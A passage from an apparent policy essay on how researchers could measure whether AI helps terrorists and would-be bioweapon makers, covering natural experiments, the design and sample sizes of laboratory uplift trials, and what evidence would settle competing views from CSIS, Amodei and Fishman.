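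Researchers can also compare types of attacker. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) examines how four categories of attacker misuse a range of AI tools. Comparing what attackers achieve with AI, as well as how they use it, would show whether isolated beginners gain more than established groups, as the argument for new actors implies.

Several researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended natural experiments, in which outside events determine who has access to AI. For instance, a company might greatly strengthen one chatbot's safeguards on a particular date. If the chatbot had been helping plotters, those who relied on it should get less far afterwards, unless they switched to another. But only about a dozen plots are known from a two-year period, which is far too few for this method to work yet.

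### Repeating the laboratory trials

Trials avoid many of these difficulties because they assign access to AI at random, but the existing ones differ too much to show a trend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists some studies with as few as eight participants and others with 100 or more, using different tasks and models. If two of them get different results, we can't tell whether AI has improved or the test was easier.

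A better series of studies would repeat the same tasks with each generation of models and recruit similar people each time. One group would keep using an older model, so that researchers could separate the effect of better models from the effect of people becoming more used to chatbots. Other groups would include people trained to use AI well and people with some laboratory experience. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting how people do alone, how the AI does alone, and how they do together. This would show whether users are failing to use a capable model well or the model isn't good enough.

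It will become harder to keep a comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots at home. The Active Site trial blocked chatbots on its computers, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools. Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four made no difference. A future trial might have to give its comparison group an older version of the web.

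Trials also need enough participants to detect the effect. One of Righetti's warning levels would be reached if a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. If about 7 percent of the internet group succeeded, as in the Active Site trial, reliably detecting a rise to 17 percent would take roughly 130 to 150 people per group, nearly twice as many as that trial had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter standard for claiming a new effect, with a false alarm only once in 200 tests instead of once in 20, which would require about 250 people per group.

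Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree with this approach. After piloting their own study, they concluded that uplift research should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test statistically whether uplift occurred. Such descriptions can show why participants failed and whether a better model would have helped. But distinguishing a 1.4-fold gain from a tenfold gain still requires counting how many people succeed.

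### What each view would have to concede

People who think AI only makes terrorism more efficient would have to give up that view if beginners with AI finished a whole laboratory sequence several times as often as beginners without it, or if untrained people working alone repeatedly carried out attacks that once took a cell. Either result would mean that AI can replace skills or accomplices that CSIS expects to remain scarce. A large, lasting fall in the share of plots that police stop would also count against CSIS, which expects AI to help the police too. A steep rise in plots involving chatbots, or even in bombings, would still be consistent with AI only making terrorism more efficient.

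A trial could refute Amodei, but a few more years without a biological attack wouldn't. If models matched the best virologists on written tests, and a large trial found that novices trained to use them did hardly better than novices with only the internet, he would have to concede that AI can't yet supply the ability his argument requires. He could reply that the next models would be different, but this would become less convincing each time a trial of newer models gave the same result.

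If the novices succeeded instead, we could start to test Amodei's assumption about motive. If he is right, failed attempts and arrests should become more common well before a successful attack, because many more people could make a dangerous virus. If the ability were widespread for ten years and almost no one tried to use it, people willing to do so would have to be much rarer than he fears.

Fishman's view is the easiest to test soon, because he expects attacks with self-guided drones within the next few years. He would have to concede if these drones and AI agents became cheap and common but attackers who used them still depended on organisations for training, money and parts. Regular drone attacks by one or two people with no organisation behind them would support his view. CSIS would then have to accept that AI had brought new actors, even if each attack killed only a few people. Greater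 efficiency in a large group like Boko Haram wouldn't support Fishman's view.
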